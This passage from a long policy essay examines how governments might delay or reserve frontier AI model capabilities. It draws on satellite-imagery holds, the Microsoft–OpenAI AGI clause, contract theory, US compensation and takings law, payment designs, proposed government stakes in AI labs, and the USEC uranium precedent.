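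The request had mixed results. Kevin O'Connell, who used to run the US Office of Space Commerce, said that competitors, including Chinese ones, quickly offered images of the same places. In May, The Washington Post mapped damage to at least 228 structures and pieces of equipment at 15 US military sites. *The Gulf states did not buy imagery independence* (Kelevitch, 2026) reports that the Post's journalists used satellite images published by Iranian media and checked most of them against free European images.

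But the hold may still have denied Iran some timely images while failing to hide the damage. Planning a missile strike on troops requires a sharp image within hours, whereas a journalist counting wrecked hangars can use a blurred one from last week. The hold may also have suited officials for another reason. Abdel-Ghani (2026) notes in *US blocks satellite imagery to conceal the impact of its strikes* that early images had shown American missiles hitting civilian targets and more damage to US bases than the administration had admitted. A contract that lets officials withhold something for security needs a way to check that security is their real reason.

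The 2001 purchase succeeded under conditions that an AI lab can rarely offer. Only Space Imaging had the product, the purchase covered a defined area and period, and the company could still sell images of the rest of the world. If several labs have similar models, a government that buys exclusive use from one must also buy it from the others or persuade them to wait. The price would also be much higher. In the example, a 30-day delay costs the lab $820 million, more than 400 times what the Pentagon paid for its first month of Ikonos images.

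Satellite law also shows that a clause meant to expire when a rival catches up can remain in force long afterwards. New Space Economy (2026) describes the Kyl-Bingaman Amendment as one of the best-known controls on image resolution. Congress passed it in 1996 to prevent American companies from selling images of Israel sharper than those commercially available elsewhere. Officials set the limit at two metres and kept it there until 2020, although images from a French satellite had been on sale at about half a metre since 2012. The rule depended on what foreign competitors sold, but officials decided when to update the limit.

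### The clause that depended on AGI

For years, OpenAI's contract with Microsoft depended on whether OpenAI had reached a particular AI capability. When Microsoft invested $1 billion in 2019, it got rights to commercialise OpenAI's technology, but only until OpenAI achieved AGI. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, and OpenAI's board was to decide when such a system existed.

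Neither company could have settled a dispute by applying that definition, because it does not specify which jobs count, how well a system must perform them or how much human help it may have. The board also had an interest in declaring AGI, since doing so would free OpenAI from sharing its most valuable product.

The Information reported in December 2024 that Microsoft and OpenAI had agreed to define AGI as systems able to generate about $100 billion in profits. Profit is easier to measure than intelligence, but it depends on prices, competition and the cost of computers as well as on what a model can do. By 2026 OpenAI had far more capable models than in 2024 but was still making large losses.

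In October 2025 Microsoft and OpenAI assigned an independent panel of experts to verify AGI and reduced how much depended on the panel's decision. Microsoft kept its rights to models and products until 2032, including any created after AGI. Its rights to confidential research methods would end when the panel confirmed AGI or in 2030, whichever came first. The companies also allowed OpenAI to sell access to US national security customers through any cloud provider. Without that exception, Microsoft's exclusive rights could have obstructed the government's purchases.

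An amendment in April 2026 moved further towards fixed dates. OpenAI would share revenue with Microsoft, up to a total limit, until 2030 regardless of technical progress. Microsoft's licence would run until 2032 but would no longer be exclusive.

Over seven years, two rich companies with a strong interest in cooperating went from tying their main commercial terms to a capability threshold to tying them to fixed dates. A date is easy to check, and each side can plan around it. Governments will find fixed dates less satisfactory, because a date agreed today may fall before a dangerous model exists, or years after everyone else has one.

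### What a contract leaves open

Economists call a contract incomplete when it does not specify what each party must do in every possible situation. The parties may fail to foresee a situation, or they may foresee it but be unable to describe it precisely. They may also both know what has happened but be unable to prove it to a judge. All three problems affect AI contracts, and the third is worse when the evidence is classified.

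Oliver Hart, working with Sanford Grossman and later with John Moore, argued that the crucial question is who decides matters the contract doesn't cover. They called this power residual control. It affects how much each side invests, because a party that later needs the other's permission may have to give up part of its profit to get it.

Suppose a lab could spend 6 to turn a reserved model into a safe commercial product worth 10, and the contract doesn't mention this product. If the state has residual control, it can refuse permission until the lab agrees to share the proceeds. With an equal split, the lab would receive 5 after spending 6, so it wouldn't develop the product, and the net gain of 4 would be lost. If the lab has residual control, it keeps the full 10, so it develops the product.

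The same reasoning sometimes favours the state. An agency will hesitate to build a test facility or supply secret data if the lab can sell the results. Hart's theory therefore suggests giving residual control to whichever party makes the most important investment. That is normally the lab for a general model financed by shareholders, but it may be the state for a version the lab adapted with intelligence reports and public money.

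### A sample clause and four tests

Suppose an agency pays a lab to improve a general model's ability to find flaws in internet routers. The contract might say:

1. The reserved capability is finding unknown flaws in the routers on the attached list. A model has it if it solves at least 30% of 200 sealed test problems, using the software tools that both sides have agreed.
2. The lab tells the agency within five days when a model passes. The agency then has 30 days to examine it before any other customer.
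3. During those 30 days, the agency may reserve the capability for 90 more days at an agreed price. The lab may sell the model meanwhile if it blocks the reserved use.
4. The reservation ends as soon as another developer releases a model that passes the same test.
5. Three experts with security clearances settle any dispute within ten days. Each side picks one, and those two pick the third. If they miss the deadline, the lab may sell.
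6. The agency may extend the reservation once, by 90 days. A longer period needs a new agreement, which the lab may refuse.
7. The lab may sell any capability that this clause does not name.

If the model unexpectedly turns out to be good at breaking a common form of encryption, the last rule lets the lab sell that skill immediately, which officials would probably not accept. A vaguer definition, such as "any capability important to national security", would cover the skill, but it would also give the agency a claim on almost everything the model does well. It would be better to require the lab to report unexpected skills and wait 30 days before selling them, without letting the agency reserve them automatically. Officials would then have time to warn people who need protection and to make an offer.

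If the lab cannot block the reserved use without making the product worse at ordinary programming, the clause keeps the whole product off the market. The parties should agree on a separate, much higher price for that case.

When a Chinese company publishes a model's weights, the experts can run the sealed test on their own computers. If the company only sells access, the experts would have to send the problems to its servers, so they would need a second set that they are willing to reveal. The lab should be able to demand this test, since an agency that wants to keep its reservation has little reason to look for competitors. No test will detect a foreign lab that has the capability and hides it, and in that case the reservation continues after the secret has lost most of its value.

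Suppose the model solves 57 of 200 problems (28.5%) and narrowly fails. If that is its true success rate, it would pass on about one in three new sets of 200 equally difficult problems. The agency would want another attempt, and the lab would not. A rule that only the first official run counts would settle the dispute but sometimes give the wrong answer.

The tools a model is given can affect its score more than chance does. GPT-4, for example, scored much higher on SWE-Bench inside Devin, so the sample clause specifies the tools in advance. The clause also has outsiders settle disputes. Under the June order, by contrast, the head of an agency that may want to use the capability decides whether a model is covered.

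**Repeated extension.** Planet's 14-day delay became an indefinite hold within weeks. The sample clause caps the total delay at 210 days, including the first look, and lets the lab sell after that unless it has agreed to wait longer. That limit is still slightly longer than the six-month delay in the earlier example, which was expensive for a lab that waited alone.

The limit is also weak because only one agency has signed the contract, and the Commerce Secretary could still send the lab an is-informed letter on day 211. American courts often excuse the government from its contracts when it acts in a public and general way, such as by passing a law. A letter to a single company is harder to describe as general, so the lab might win, but its product would be off the market during the case. The lab's right to refuse a longer reservation also gives it little protection if it depends on government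 business, as Xerox did when it agreed not to publish Merkle's work.

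## Whether compensation can make the lab and its investors whole

If officials block a sale despite a contract, or the lab agrees to delay one, the lab will want compensation for its losses. US law gives owners some rights to payment when the government uses a private invention or keeps it secret, but Congress wrote most of these rights for patents, and they seldom cover lost sales.

### What inventors have received for secrecy

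Section 183 of the Invention Secrecy Act lets an inventor claim "just compensation" for the damage a secrecy order causes and for any use the government makes of the invention. The claim goes first to the agency that asked for the order. If the two sides cannot agree, the agency may pay up to 75% of what it considers fair, and the inventor can sue for the rest.

Very few inventors have claimed compensation for secrecy orders. The House Committee on Government Operations' *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980) counted 29 claims to the Defense Department since 1945, fewer than one for every thousand secrecy orders that military agencies had requested. Only nine led to any payment, according to *Patent Secrecy Orders* (Maune, 2012). Ten were refused, and the others were still pending or in court. The committee called the right to compensation "more illusory than real" and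 found that neither the patent office nor the military's patent board tracked the payments.

Two of the largest settlements concerned radar inventions that were under secrecy orders from 1941 to 1945. International Telephone and Telegraph settled in 1961 for $1 million, plus yearly licence fees totalling up to $2.9 million over twelve years. General Electric settled in 1977 for $400,000, plus $875,000 for future use. Both companies claimed for the government's use of their radar, not for lost sales to other customers. They were paid 16 and 32 years after the secrecy ended. The Federation of American Scientists (2016) reports a more recent and much smaller settlement, in which two private inventors, Budimir and Desanka Damnjanovic, settled for $63,000 in December 2015.

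Courts require proof of actual damage and that the secrecy order caused it. In the U.S. Court of Federal Claims' *Linick v. USA* (2012), James Linick, an engineer who designed guided munitions, asked for $2.5 million. The Army wanted to keep his inventions from others but never wanted to use them itself. Linick had sold earlier patents to the Swedish company Bofors for $2 million and argued that he would have sold his improved version too. The judge awarded nothing because Linick had failed to interest the Army or several defence companies in the technology before the first secrecy order, when he was free to show it to them.

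In *Constant v. United States* (1982), a court rejected a claim for profits lost during a 15-month secrecy order on a radar system for identifying vehicles. The inventor had not built the system before the order ended, and no American market for such systems ever developed.

Farrand Optical did better because the government had used its invention, an arrangement of lenses for aircraft gunsights. The company turned down an offer of $30,000 in 1954 and later won a judgment of more than $650,000, according to Dignan's *Patents*. But in *Farrand Optical Co. v. United States* (1963), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit ordered a new calculation. The court excluded parts of the gunsight whose development the government had already funded, so that the government would not pay twice. A government-backed lab could expect a similar deduction for any capability that public money helped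 to build.

An AI lab would have better evidence than Linick, because it has customers, published prices and sales figures for its earlier models. But section 183 covers only secrecy orders on patent applications, so a lab would get nothing under it if officials stopped a launch with an export letter.

Provisions in two other laws leave a similar gap, because none of them gives an owner a right to payment for sales it loses because its information is Restricted Data. Under the Atomic Energy Act, an inventor can seek a royalty when the government makes a nuclear patent available to others, or an award for a weapons invention that the Act makes unpatentable. Under the U.S. Code's *Patent application disclosures*, the government must also pay if it passes Restricted Data from a private patent application to another country.

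The other law, section 1498 of title 28, lets a patent owner sue when the government or its contractors use an invention without permission. It would help a lab if an agency copied a patented training method, but not if the agency only stopped the lab from selling a model.

The government has paid far more in disputes over using private technology than it paid the Damnjanovics for keeping theirs secret. In 2017 it contributed $12.5 million to settle a patent suit by Advanced Aerospace Technologies, according to the law firm Knobbe Martens. Law Journal Newsletters' *In the Courts* (2015) reports that the government paid $45 million to Northrop Grumman, which had accused federal agencies of misusing its trade secrets in a satellite programme.

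### Whether a ban on sales is a taking

The Fifth Amendment requires just compensation when the government takes private property for public use. If officials seized a lab's model weights, the lab would have an obvious claim. A ban on sales is harder to classify as a taking because the lab still has its model.

Trade secrets count as property, as the U.S. Supreme Court held in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984). Pesticide makers had to send safety data to the Environmental Protection Agency, which could later disclose some of it or use it to assess a competitor's product. Whether this was a taking depended on what the government had promised when the company submitted the data. Between October 1972 and September 1978, the law guaranteed that the agency would protect trade secrets, so breaking that promise could be a taking. Monsanto had no claim for data it submitted before then, when there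 was no promise, or afterwards, when the law gave companies notice of how the agency might use their data.

If officials gave a lab's training methods to a competitor after promising in writing to protect them, the lab would have a strong claim. A ban on sales would not support the same claim, because it does not give the lab's secrets to anyone. The government could argue that a lab accepts the terms of voluntary review when it submits a model. That argument would be stronger against the large labs that heard the terms of the White House framework in August 2026 than against a small lab that has never seen them. Even a lab with a good claim would have to miss its launch before seeking compensation, because the Supreme Court ruled that an owner cannot stop a lawful taking if it can sue for money later.

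Judges assess most restrictions on property using the factors in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Penn Central Transportation Co. v. New York City* (1978). They consider the economic loss, the owner's reasonable expectations when it invested, and the character of the government's action. In that case, New York had refused to let the owner of Grand Central Terminal build an office tower above the station. The Court found no taking that would require compensation, partly because the owner could still run the station and earn a reasonable return.

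In the earlier example, a lab lost $13.5 billion in sales when it alone had to delay its launch for six months. That is about 1% of the value of a company worth $1.5 trillion, as Anthropic was at its listing. Courts have rarely found a taking under these factors when the property kept at least half its value. In *Penn Central* the Court considered the owner's whole site, not just the space above the station. This weakens the argument the lab would make, that the relevant property is the model, which earned nothing during the ban. In a 2002 case about a 32-month ban on building near Lake Tahoe, the Court also held that such a ban was not automatically a taking, though it suggested that bans of more than a year deserve special scepticism.

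The expectations factor is more evenly balanced. Labs spent billions of dollars when no law stopped them from selling access to their models. But since June 2026 they have known that the government may intervene, and Anthropic warns investors about this in its prospectus.

The government's best precedent is *Mitchell Arms, Inc. v. U.S.* (1993), decided by the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit. Mitchell had permits to import about 9,000 rifles from Yugoslavia. In March 1989, officials told the company it could rely on those permits, and it confirmed an order. A week after announcing that they would stop processing new applications, officials suspended the existing permits too, and they later banned the rifles. Mitchell claimed compensation because it had signed the contract in reliance on the permits. The court decided that this reliance was not property. Go Syfert's *Mitchell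 Arms, Inc. v. United States* collects later decisions that read the case as denying a property right in expected sales that need a government licence.

In *American Pelagic Fishing Company, L.P. v. United States* (2004), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit overturned a $37.3 million award to a company that had lost its permission to fish. That court, too, found that the company had no property right the government could take.

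A lab could distinguish its case from Mitchell's because the law generally prohibited gun imports without permission, whereas Anthropic needed no licence to sell access to Fable 5 when it launched the model. Government lawyers would reply that the Export Control Reform Act dates from 2018, so every recent model was already subject to it. They could cite *McCutchen v. United States* (2021), in which owners of banned gun accessories failed to get compensation. The judges required a property right that held even against a valid use of an existing statute.

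The lab would naturally answer that the order was not a valid use of the Act, because remote access to a model is not an export. That would be a good reason for a judge to cancel the order and let sales resume, but it would undermine a claim for compensation, since a takings claim generally requires the lab to accept that the government acted lawfully. The lab would therefore struggle to seek both remedies in the same case.

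The lab has a better argument from fairness, because the public benefits from secrecy while the lab's shareholders alone bear the loss. Officials would also think harder before asking for secrecy if they had to compensate the lab for it. The government's best answer is that owners have never had a right to sell dangerous products to anyone they like, and that it could hardly regulate at all if it had to pay every company whose sales it restricted. The government would probably win if the delay lasted only weeks or months. The lab would have a real chance if the ban were indefinite and an intelligence agency was using the model in the meantime, because that looks much more like the state taking the model for itself.

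### Who bore the cost of the June shutdown

No public record shows that the government paid Anthropic, its investors or its customers for the shutdown of June 2026. In its 30 June notice, reproduced in Willison (2026), Anthropic mentioned only the end of the controls and the return of access. According to Mayer Brown, Legion LegalTech asked the court in its lawsuit to cancel and block the order.

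The settlement transferred value to the government, because Anthropic promised officials computing power and staff time. The company can probably still sue, since the usual time limit for claims against the United States is six years. It has little reason to, because its direct loss was modest and it would be suing a government that can impose the same restriction again.

### A formula for full compensation

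Full compensation would leave the lab as well off as if it had launched on time. Let *D* be the sales it loses during the delay and *K* the later sales it loses because some customers stay away. Let *m* be the profit it would have made on each dollar of those sales, and *U* the value of any extra research that withholding the model allows. The payment is then

*m* × (*D* + *K*) − *U*.

In the six-month example, the lab that waits alone loses $7.5 billion in sales during the delay and $6 billion afterwards. If it would have kept 60 cents of each dollar as profit and gets no research benefit from waiting, the payment is $8.1 billion. The table shows other profit margins and other shares of customers lost.

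| Profit on each dollar of lost sales | No customers leave | 10% leave | 20% leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 cents | $2.0 billion | $5.4 billion | $8.8 billion |
| 60 cents | $3.0 billion | $8.1 billion | $13.2 billion |
| 80 cents | $4.0 billion | $10.8 billion | $17.6 billion |

The two inputs can change the payment almost ninefold, and outsiders can't easily check either. The margin depends on how much cost the lab saves by not serving a customer who leaves, not on the company's overall profit rate. OpenAI loses money overall, but it still loses income when a customer leaves. A lab with long computing contracts saves little when this happens, so it needs a larger payment.

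Internal use is easy to count wrongly because only the extra research that comes from withholding should reduce the payment. In the earlier example, computers freed from serving customers let the lab finish its next model six months sooner. This added $6 billion of sales and, at 60 cents of profit per dollar, $3.6 billion of profit. Subtracting that profit from $8.1 billion seems to leave $4.5 billion.

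A payment of $4.5 billion is too low. The 60-cent margin assumes that the lab saves 40 cents on every dollar of sales it misses, mostly by giving up computers. If it keeps them for research, it saves nothing on the $7.5 billion of sales it misses during the delay, so its loss is $3 billion higher and the correct payment is $7.5 billion. If every lab had to wait, the same method would give a payment of $1.4 billion.

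Late payment adds to investors' losses. If they need a return of 15% a year and are owed $7.5 billion, they would need about $11.4 billion if payment came three years late. Linick waited nearly three years just for the Army's answer to his claim. US law generally allows interest on claims against the government only if a statute or contract provides for it, or if the claim is for a taking.

A payment to the company may also fail to reach some of the people who lost money. An investor who sells shares in the week of a ban takes the loss, and whoever bought those shares benefits from any compensation the company later receives.

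### Four ways to pay

The government could pay the lab after the event, agree a fee in advance, promise to buy a certain amount from it, or pay for each month of delay. It could also pay in shares or other forms of ownership, which raise separate problems.

| Payment | Inflated claims | Valuing a secret | Whether the money is there | Temptation to build something worth hiding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
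| After the event | The lab can exaggerate the sales it would have made | Easier if a competitor has since sold something similar | A court can order payment, perhaps years later | Low, if the lab must prove lost sales |
| Fee agreed in advance | The lab can exaggerate only while bargaining | Both sides may be guessing about an unfinished model | Secure if Congress provides it when the parties sign | High, if the fee rises with the danger |
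| Guaranteed purchase | Prices that other customers pay offer a check | The parties must agree mainly on price and quantity | Depends on later budgets unless Congress pays at the start | Moderate, since the lab builds what the agency wants |
| Payment per month | The lab can exaggerate when the parties set the rate | As hard as for a fee | The lab can resume sales if payments stop | High, if the rate exceeds the monthly loss |

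If a lab never launches a model, it can only estimate the sales it lost. GPT-6.2, for instance, was disappointing, but if officials had blocked its launch, OpenAI could have sincerely claimed compensation for sales the model would never have made.

Arbitration could help set the amount of compensation. The pesticide law in the *Monsanto* case required a company that relied on a competitor's data to offer to pay for it, and an arbitrator set the price if the two could not agree. For AI, the lab and the government could each submit a figure to arbitrators with security clearances, who would have to choose one figure unchanged. A lab that asked for far too much would risk getting the government's figure.

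Secrecy need not prevent a valuation. In 1958 a federal appeals court held in *Halpern v. United States* that an inventor could seek compensation while his invention was still secret, with a closed trial if the judge could protect the information. Maune proposes a compensation board that would consider an invention's usefulness, novelty, importance and development cost, and would pay even if the government never used the invention. The agency that has to pay would then no longer decide the value. Maune also argues that the government cannot call an invention worthless without admitting that it should not have kept the invention secret. This confuses danger with commercial value, because a better way to guide a missile may be worth hiding even if nobody wants to buy it.

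Officials generally cannot commit money that Congress has not provided, so an agency's promise to pay for a two-year delay may depend on next year's budget. Congress could put the whole amount in a separate account at the start. The contract could also let the lab sell its model as soon as a payment is late. This would be quicker than a lawsuit, but the government could still respond with an export order.

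A guaranteed purchase gives agencies something to use, but at 60 cents of profit on the dollar, they would have to buy $13.5 billion worth to replace the $8.1 billion of profit in the example. Those purchases would equal about an eighth of what US intelligence agencies received in 2024. Filling the orders would also use computers, leaving the lab fewer for research.

A monthly payment makes officials regularly reconsider whether secrecy is worth the price. But a flat monthly rate matches the lab's losses poorly. The lab loses $3.6 billion in later profit from customers who leave on the first day, even if the ban is short, and another $750 million for each month of delay.

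| Length of delay | Lab's loss | Payment at a flat $1.35 billion a month |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | $4.35 billion | $1.35 billion |
| 6 months | $8.1 billion | $8.1 billion |
| 12 months | $12.6 billion | $16.2 billion |

At the flat rate, the lab gains $600 million from each extra month of secrecy after the sixth, so it would have a reason to work slowly on the safeguards that might let officials lift the ban. A starting payment of $3.6 billion followed by $750 million a month would fit the example better. The high starting payment would also discourage officials from imposing short bans for weak reasons.

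### Paying for danger

Suppose a lab could spend $1 billion to give a model a hacking skill that no ordinary customer wants, and officials would pay $3 billion to keep it secret. If the payment is based on how much officials fear the skill, the lab makes $2 billion by creating a danger. If it is based on lost sales, the lab gets nothing, so it has no reason to develop the skill.

In the earlier bargain, a price of 8 left both sides better off. A strict lost-sales rule would set the price at 6, which only covers the lab's loss. The lab would then gain nothing by agreeing, so it would have little reason to tell officials about a capability they have not noticed. A small fixed reward for reporting might solve this, provided it does not rise with the danger.

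Full compensation can also encourage too much investment in products that the state is likely to ban. The economists Lawrence Blume, Daniel Rubinfeld and Perry Shapiro described this problem in 1984 for people who build on land the government may later need. Suppose a lab can spend $4 billion on a capability that would bring in $6 billion, but there is an even chance that officials will keep it secret. Without compensation, the lab expects to receive $3 billion, so it does not build the capability. With full compensation, it receives $6 billion either way, so it builds the capability even though customers may never use it.

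The lab could bear part of the loss, as a driver pays the first part of an insurance claim. If the government covered only losses after the first 30 days, a lab would still have some reason to avoid capabilities that officials were likely to restrict. But in the example of the lab that waits alone, the lab would have to absorb about $1.2 billion in missed sales, which a small lab might be unable to do. The temptation to develop such capabilities is also weaker for general models than for specialised ones, because a model often becomes better at hacking as it becomes better at programming, whether or not anyone pays for the hacking.

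### Losses that a payment does not repair

Paying the lab does not help a hospital that could have used the withheld model to repair its software. The government could compensate users as well, but deciding which ones would be hard. A hospital that suffers an attack would have to prove a much more complicated chain of events than the one Linick failed to prove: that it would have bought the model, that the model would have found the flaw, and that its staff would have repaired the flaw in time.

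Money also can't always bring back a market. Financial Advisor's *Congratulations, Your Genius Patent Is Now a Military Secret* describes an inventor named Geer, who applied in 2000 for a patent on a way to track stealth aircraft. He got it in 2011, after the Air Force lifted the secrecy order. Nothing came of the invention, and he blames this mostly on the decade-long delay. An AI model would be out of date well before a decade had passed.

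Researchers lose credit as well as income, and a payment to their employer gives them neither. A bonus can replace the income. To help with credit, the lab could deposit a dated, sealed copy of each secret result with an outside body, so that its discoverers could later prove they were first. But by the time the secrecy ends, someone else may have published the idea, won the prizes and trained the students who developed it further. The discoverer may also have died, as James Ellis did in November 1997, a few weeks before GCHQ made his work on public-key cryptography public.

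## Whether a government shareholding brings the two aims together

A government that owned part of a lab would lose money whenever it stopped a launch. That would give officials a reason to consider the financial cost of secrecy, without anyone having to prove lost sales to an agency or a court. How much this would influence them depends on the size of the holding and which part of the government takes the loss.

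### What a share of the loss changes

If withholding a model costs a lab's shareholders $10 billion, a state with 5% of the shares bears $500 million of the loss and the other owners bear $9.5 billion. If the state holds 50%, it bears $5 billion and the other owners combined bear the same amount.

The earlier bargain implies that the model should go on sale unless secrecy is worth at least $10 billion. A state that considers only its own loss applies a lower threshold. It withholds the model whenever secrecy is worth more than *q* × *L*, where *q* is its share and *L* is the shareholders' total loss.

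| State's share | State's loss | Other owners' loss | Secrets the state keeps although they cost more than they are worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | $10 billion | Any worth less than $10 billion |
| 5% | $0.5 billion | $9.5 billion | Those worth $0.5 billion to $10 billion |
| 50% | $5 billion | $5 billion | Those worth $5 billion to $10 billion |
| 100% | $10 billion | None | None |

If secrecy would cost the lab's owners $10 billion, a state with a 5% holding would bear $500 million of the loss. That would stop the state from imposing secrecy worth $300 million to it, but not secrecy worth $2 billion. To bear the full cost, the state would also have to compensate the other owners in cash, which would take $9.5 billion at a 5% holding and $5 billion at 50%.

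The US government already has a larger financial interest in any profitable lab than a 5% shareholding would give it, because it taxes corporate profits at 21%. If secrecy reduced a lab's taxable profit by $10 billion, the Treasury would lose $2.1 billion in tax, more than five times its 5% share of the lost after-tax profit. Labs that lose money now owe little of this tax, but once they are profitable, a 5% stake would add only modestly to the government's potential loss.

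The intelligence agency that wants secrecy would probably not bear the loss either. If a public fund held the shares for the whole population, a $500 million loss would come to about $1.50 per American, and a $5 billion loss to about $15. Few voters would notice, and the agency's budget would stay the same.

A fund that owned part of every lab would lose even less from an order against one of them. In the earlier example, a lab that waited alone for six months lost $8.1 billion in profit, including $5.1 billion from customers who left. If those customers went to other American labs with similar profit margins, and the state owned half of every lab, its gains elsewhere would cancel its share of the $5.1 billion, reducing its net loss from about $4 billion to $1.5 billion. Spreading its holdings across the industry therefore gives the state less financial reason to avoid orders against a single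 company, such as the order Anthropic received in June 2026.

### The 2026 proposals

Sam Altman first suggested a government stake to the Trump administration in early 2025. In early July 2026, days after OpenAI delayed GPT-5.6 at the government's request, the Financial Times reported that the company had discussed giving the government 5% of its shares. Tom's Hardware valued this stake at $42.6 billion, based on OpenAI's March valuation. Altman wanted every leading American lab to contribute the same share to a fund modelled on the Alaska Permanent Fund, which pays residents a yearly dividend from oil wealth.

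A source in Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* called the talks very preliminary. The government acquired its 9.9% of Intel under an existing law that subsidises chipmakers, but a deal with AI labs would probably need a new act of Congress. Some investors told Axios they saw the offer as a publicity stunt or an attempt to win favour with the administration.

President Trump had already said on 5 June that the government might take stakes in AI companies. "You make them a partnership in this revolution," he told reporters (Lichtenberg, 2026, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie it might be time*). The discussions were about companies voluntarily handing over shares, with the returns going to public purposes such as household dividends (Ma, 2026, *Former AI czar calls Sanders' proposal for government equity a 'stupidity tax'*).

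Trump also said he had spoken to all the companies about the general idea. But a month later, PYMNTS's *Anthropic, White House Have Not Discussed Government Stake in Firm* (2026) reported that Anthropic had held no such talks. Anthropic has supported a policy of national wealth funds holding stakes in AI, but that support does not commit it to giving up its own shares.

U.S. Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a much more ambitious bill, the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, on 18 June. Any company with more than $200 million a year in AI sales would have to issue enough new shares to give a public fund half of the company. A company with 100 shares would issue another 100, so an investor who had owned 10% would own 5%. Whenever the company later sold shares to raise money, it would have to give the fund an equal number, which would make raising money much more expensive.

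*Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from the Office of Senator Bernie Sanders, estimates that a 5% annual payout could give each American more than $1,000. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) says the bill is unlikely to pass a Republican Congress.

None of these ideas had produced a public agreement by early December. In October, the blogger Cameron (2026), in *Silicon Valley Socialism*, still described an AI wealth fund as an idea under discussion. Anthropic has since listed its shares, so a gift of 5%, worth about $75 billion at the listing price, would now come partly at the expense of public investors.

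### Who gets the money and who gets the votes

A financial stake determines the state's share of a lab's profit or loss, while voting rights let the state influence what the lab does. The two can be separated. In the Intel deal, the government took no board seat and agreed to vote with the company's directors on most matters, whereas a "golden share" gives a government a veto over certain decisions with little or no claim on profits. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that Lichtenberg cites, estimates that the administration holds shares, golden shares or rights to buy shares in roughly 20 companies.

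A golden share in a lab would make the problem worse, because officials could block a launch without bearing any of the cost. With non-voting ordinary shares, the state would bear some of that cost but gain no new power. These shares would still offer the lab little protection, since the Commerce Department has already stopped a launch without owning any shares.

| Proposal | State's share | Votes | Provisions on secrecy |
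|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's suggestion | 5% of each leading lab | No terms reported | None reported |
| The administration's discussions | No agreed figure | No terms reported | None reported |
| Sanders's bill | 50% of each large AI company | Full voting rights and board seats | None |

All three proposals aim to share AI wealth with the public. Sanders also wants the public to be able to slow AI down. His bill would create a seven-member commission to vote the fund's shares and choose its representatives on company boards. One commissioner would represent public safety or national security. The commission's goals would be worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency. Public safety could justify delaying a model that helps hackers, but none of the goals clearly covers hiding a capability to give the United States an advantage.

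Other parts of the bill would make secrecy harder to arrange through the fund. The commission would have to publish a complete record of its shareholder votes at least every three months. It also could not use its votes to coordinate the conduct of competing companies. Officials who wanted an industry-wide delay, which harms each lab much less than delaying alone, would therefore need a general rule or separate agreements.

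The bill would also weaken the financial argument for a stake. The fund's representatives on a company's board could pursue the commission's goals even when this hurt the other shareholders, and nobody could sue them for it. The state would bear half the loss from withholding a model, but its directors could legally disregard most of that loss.

### The uranium company with two jobs

The United States Enrichment Corporation (USEC) had to make money while carrying out a security task for the government. In February 1993, Russia agreed to dilute 500 tonnes of highly enriched uranium from dismantled weapons into reactor fuel and sell it to the United States over 20 years for about $12 billion. USEC, then a new company wholly owned by the government, became the sole American buyer. It also produced its own fuel at two government plants in Kentucky and Ohio.

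The Russian purchases competed with that production because power stations need only a certain amount of fuel. Each shipment reduced what USEC could sell from its own plants, which were expensive to run below capacity. But USEC also made money by reselling the Russian fuel, and as the only buyer it could control how a competitor's product entered the American market. It therefore had a commercial reason to remain the only buyer and to buy no more than suited its business.

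The economist Joseph Stiglitz, who led President Clinton's Council of Economic Advisers, opposed selling the company for this reason. He recalls in *Former CEA Chairman Joseph Stiglitz* that the council feared a profit-seeking USEC would try to keep Russian uranium out of the country, and then discovered that USEC had already refused a Russian offer of a substantial amount. The discovery temporarily halted the sale. Congress had authorised the sale in 1996 if USEC met eight conditions, according to Harper's Magazine's *Obama Nominee's Past Includes Botched Privatization of Uranium Company* (2009), and in July 1998 the government sold the whole company to investors for about $1.9 billion.

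USEC refused the uranium while the government still owned all its shares. In the table above, a state that owns 100% of a lab has no reason to ignore the company's losses, but full ownership did not make USEC's managers pursue the state's security aim. They were preparing the company for sale, and the Treasury stood to gain from a high price. A company that was meant to stay in state ownership might have behaved differently.

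The GAO audit *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2000) reported that USEC had paid Russia and accepted deliveries on time, and that officials were satisfied with its work. By the end of 1999 the programme was about 19 tonnes of weapons uranium behind schedule, but Russia had caused most of the delays because it was unhappy with its income from the deal.

The conflict was clearer when USEC bargained with the government. In 1999 it considered resigning as the government's agent unless it received $200 million, because falling fuel prices had reduced its profit on the Russian purchases. The Energy Department disputed its figures, and USEC stayed on without the money. The government had no plan for replacing it, although a presidential order had required one. The auditors recommended that the government write a plan and noted that USEC still put profit and shareholder value first.

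Russia's nuclear energy minister, Yevgeny Adamov, also had doubts, fearing that USEC might blame the agreement for losses that were its own fault (Government Executive, 2001). USEC (2001) replied to its critics that its purchases made the programme self-sustaining at no cost to the government. That described the purchases fairly but left out some public costs of USEC's decline. After the company decided to stop enriching uranium in Ohio, the Energy Department planned to spend $630 million on measures that included keeping the plant ready to restart.

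The purchase programme nevertheless removed all 500 tonnes before it ended in 2013, as an interviewer for the Columbia Climate School (2026) recounts. But USEC stopped production at its last plant, in Kentucky, in May 2013. In the months before, the Energy Department had transferred uranium to the company in deals that gave it operating cash. World Nuclear News' *DoE uranium transfers in question* (2014) reports that government auditors later questioned whether those deals were legal. USEC filed for bankruptcy in March 2014 and emerged that September as Centrus Energy.

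The $200 million demand is the most useful part of this history for an AI lab. A company that performs a security task nobody else is ready to take over can threaten to stop, whether or not the state owns shares. The history is less useful for judging a 5% or 50% holding, because the government went directly from owning all of USEC to owning none of it.

The comparison also fails more fundamentally, because USEC and the government disagreed about how to carry out a security task, not about whether to hide a technology. Auditors could check the tonnes of uranium delivered against the contract, but they could not measure a lab's secrecy so easily. The government also wanted USEC to buy uranium and sell it to customers, whereas a state that wants secrecy asks a lab to turn customers away. When the Energy Department wanted to hide a uranium technology, the SILEX laser process, it used classification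 law instead of shares.

### Conflicts that a stake would create

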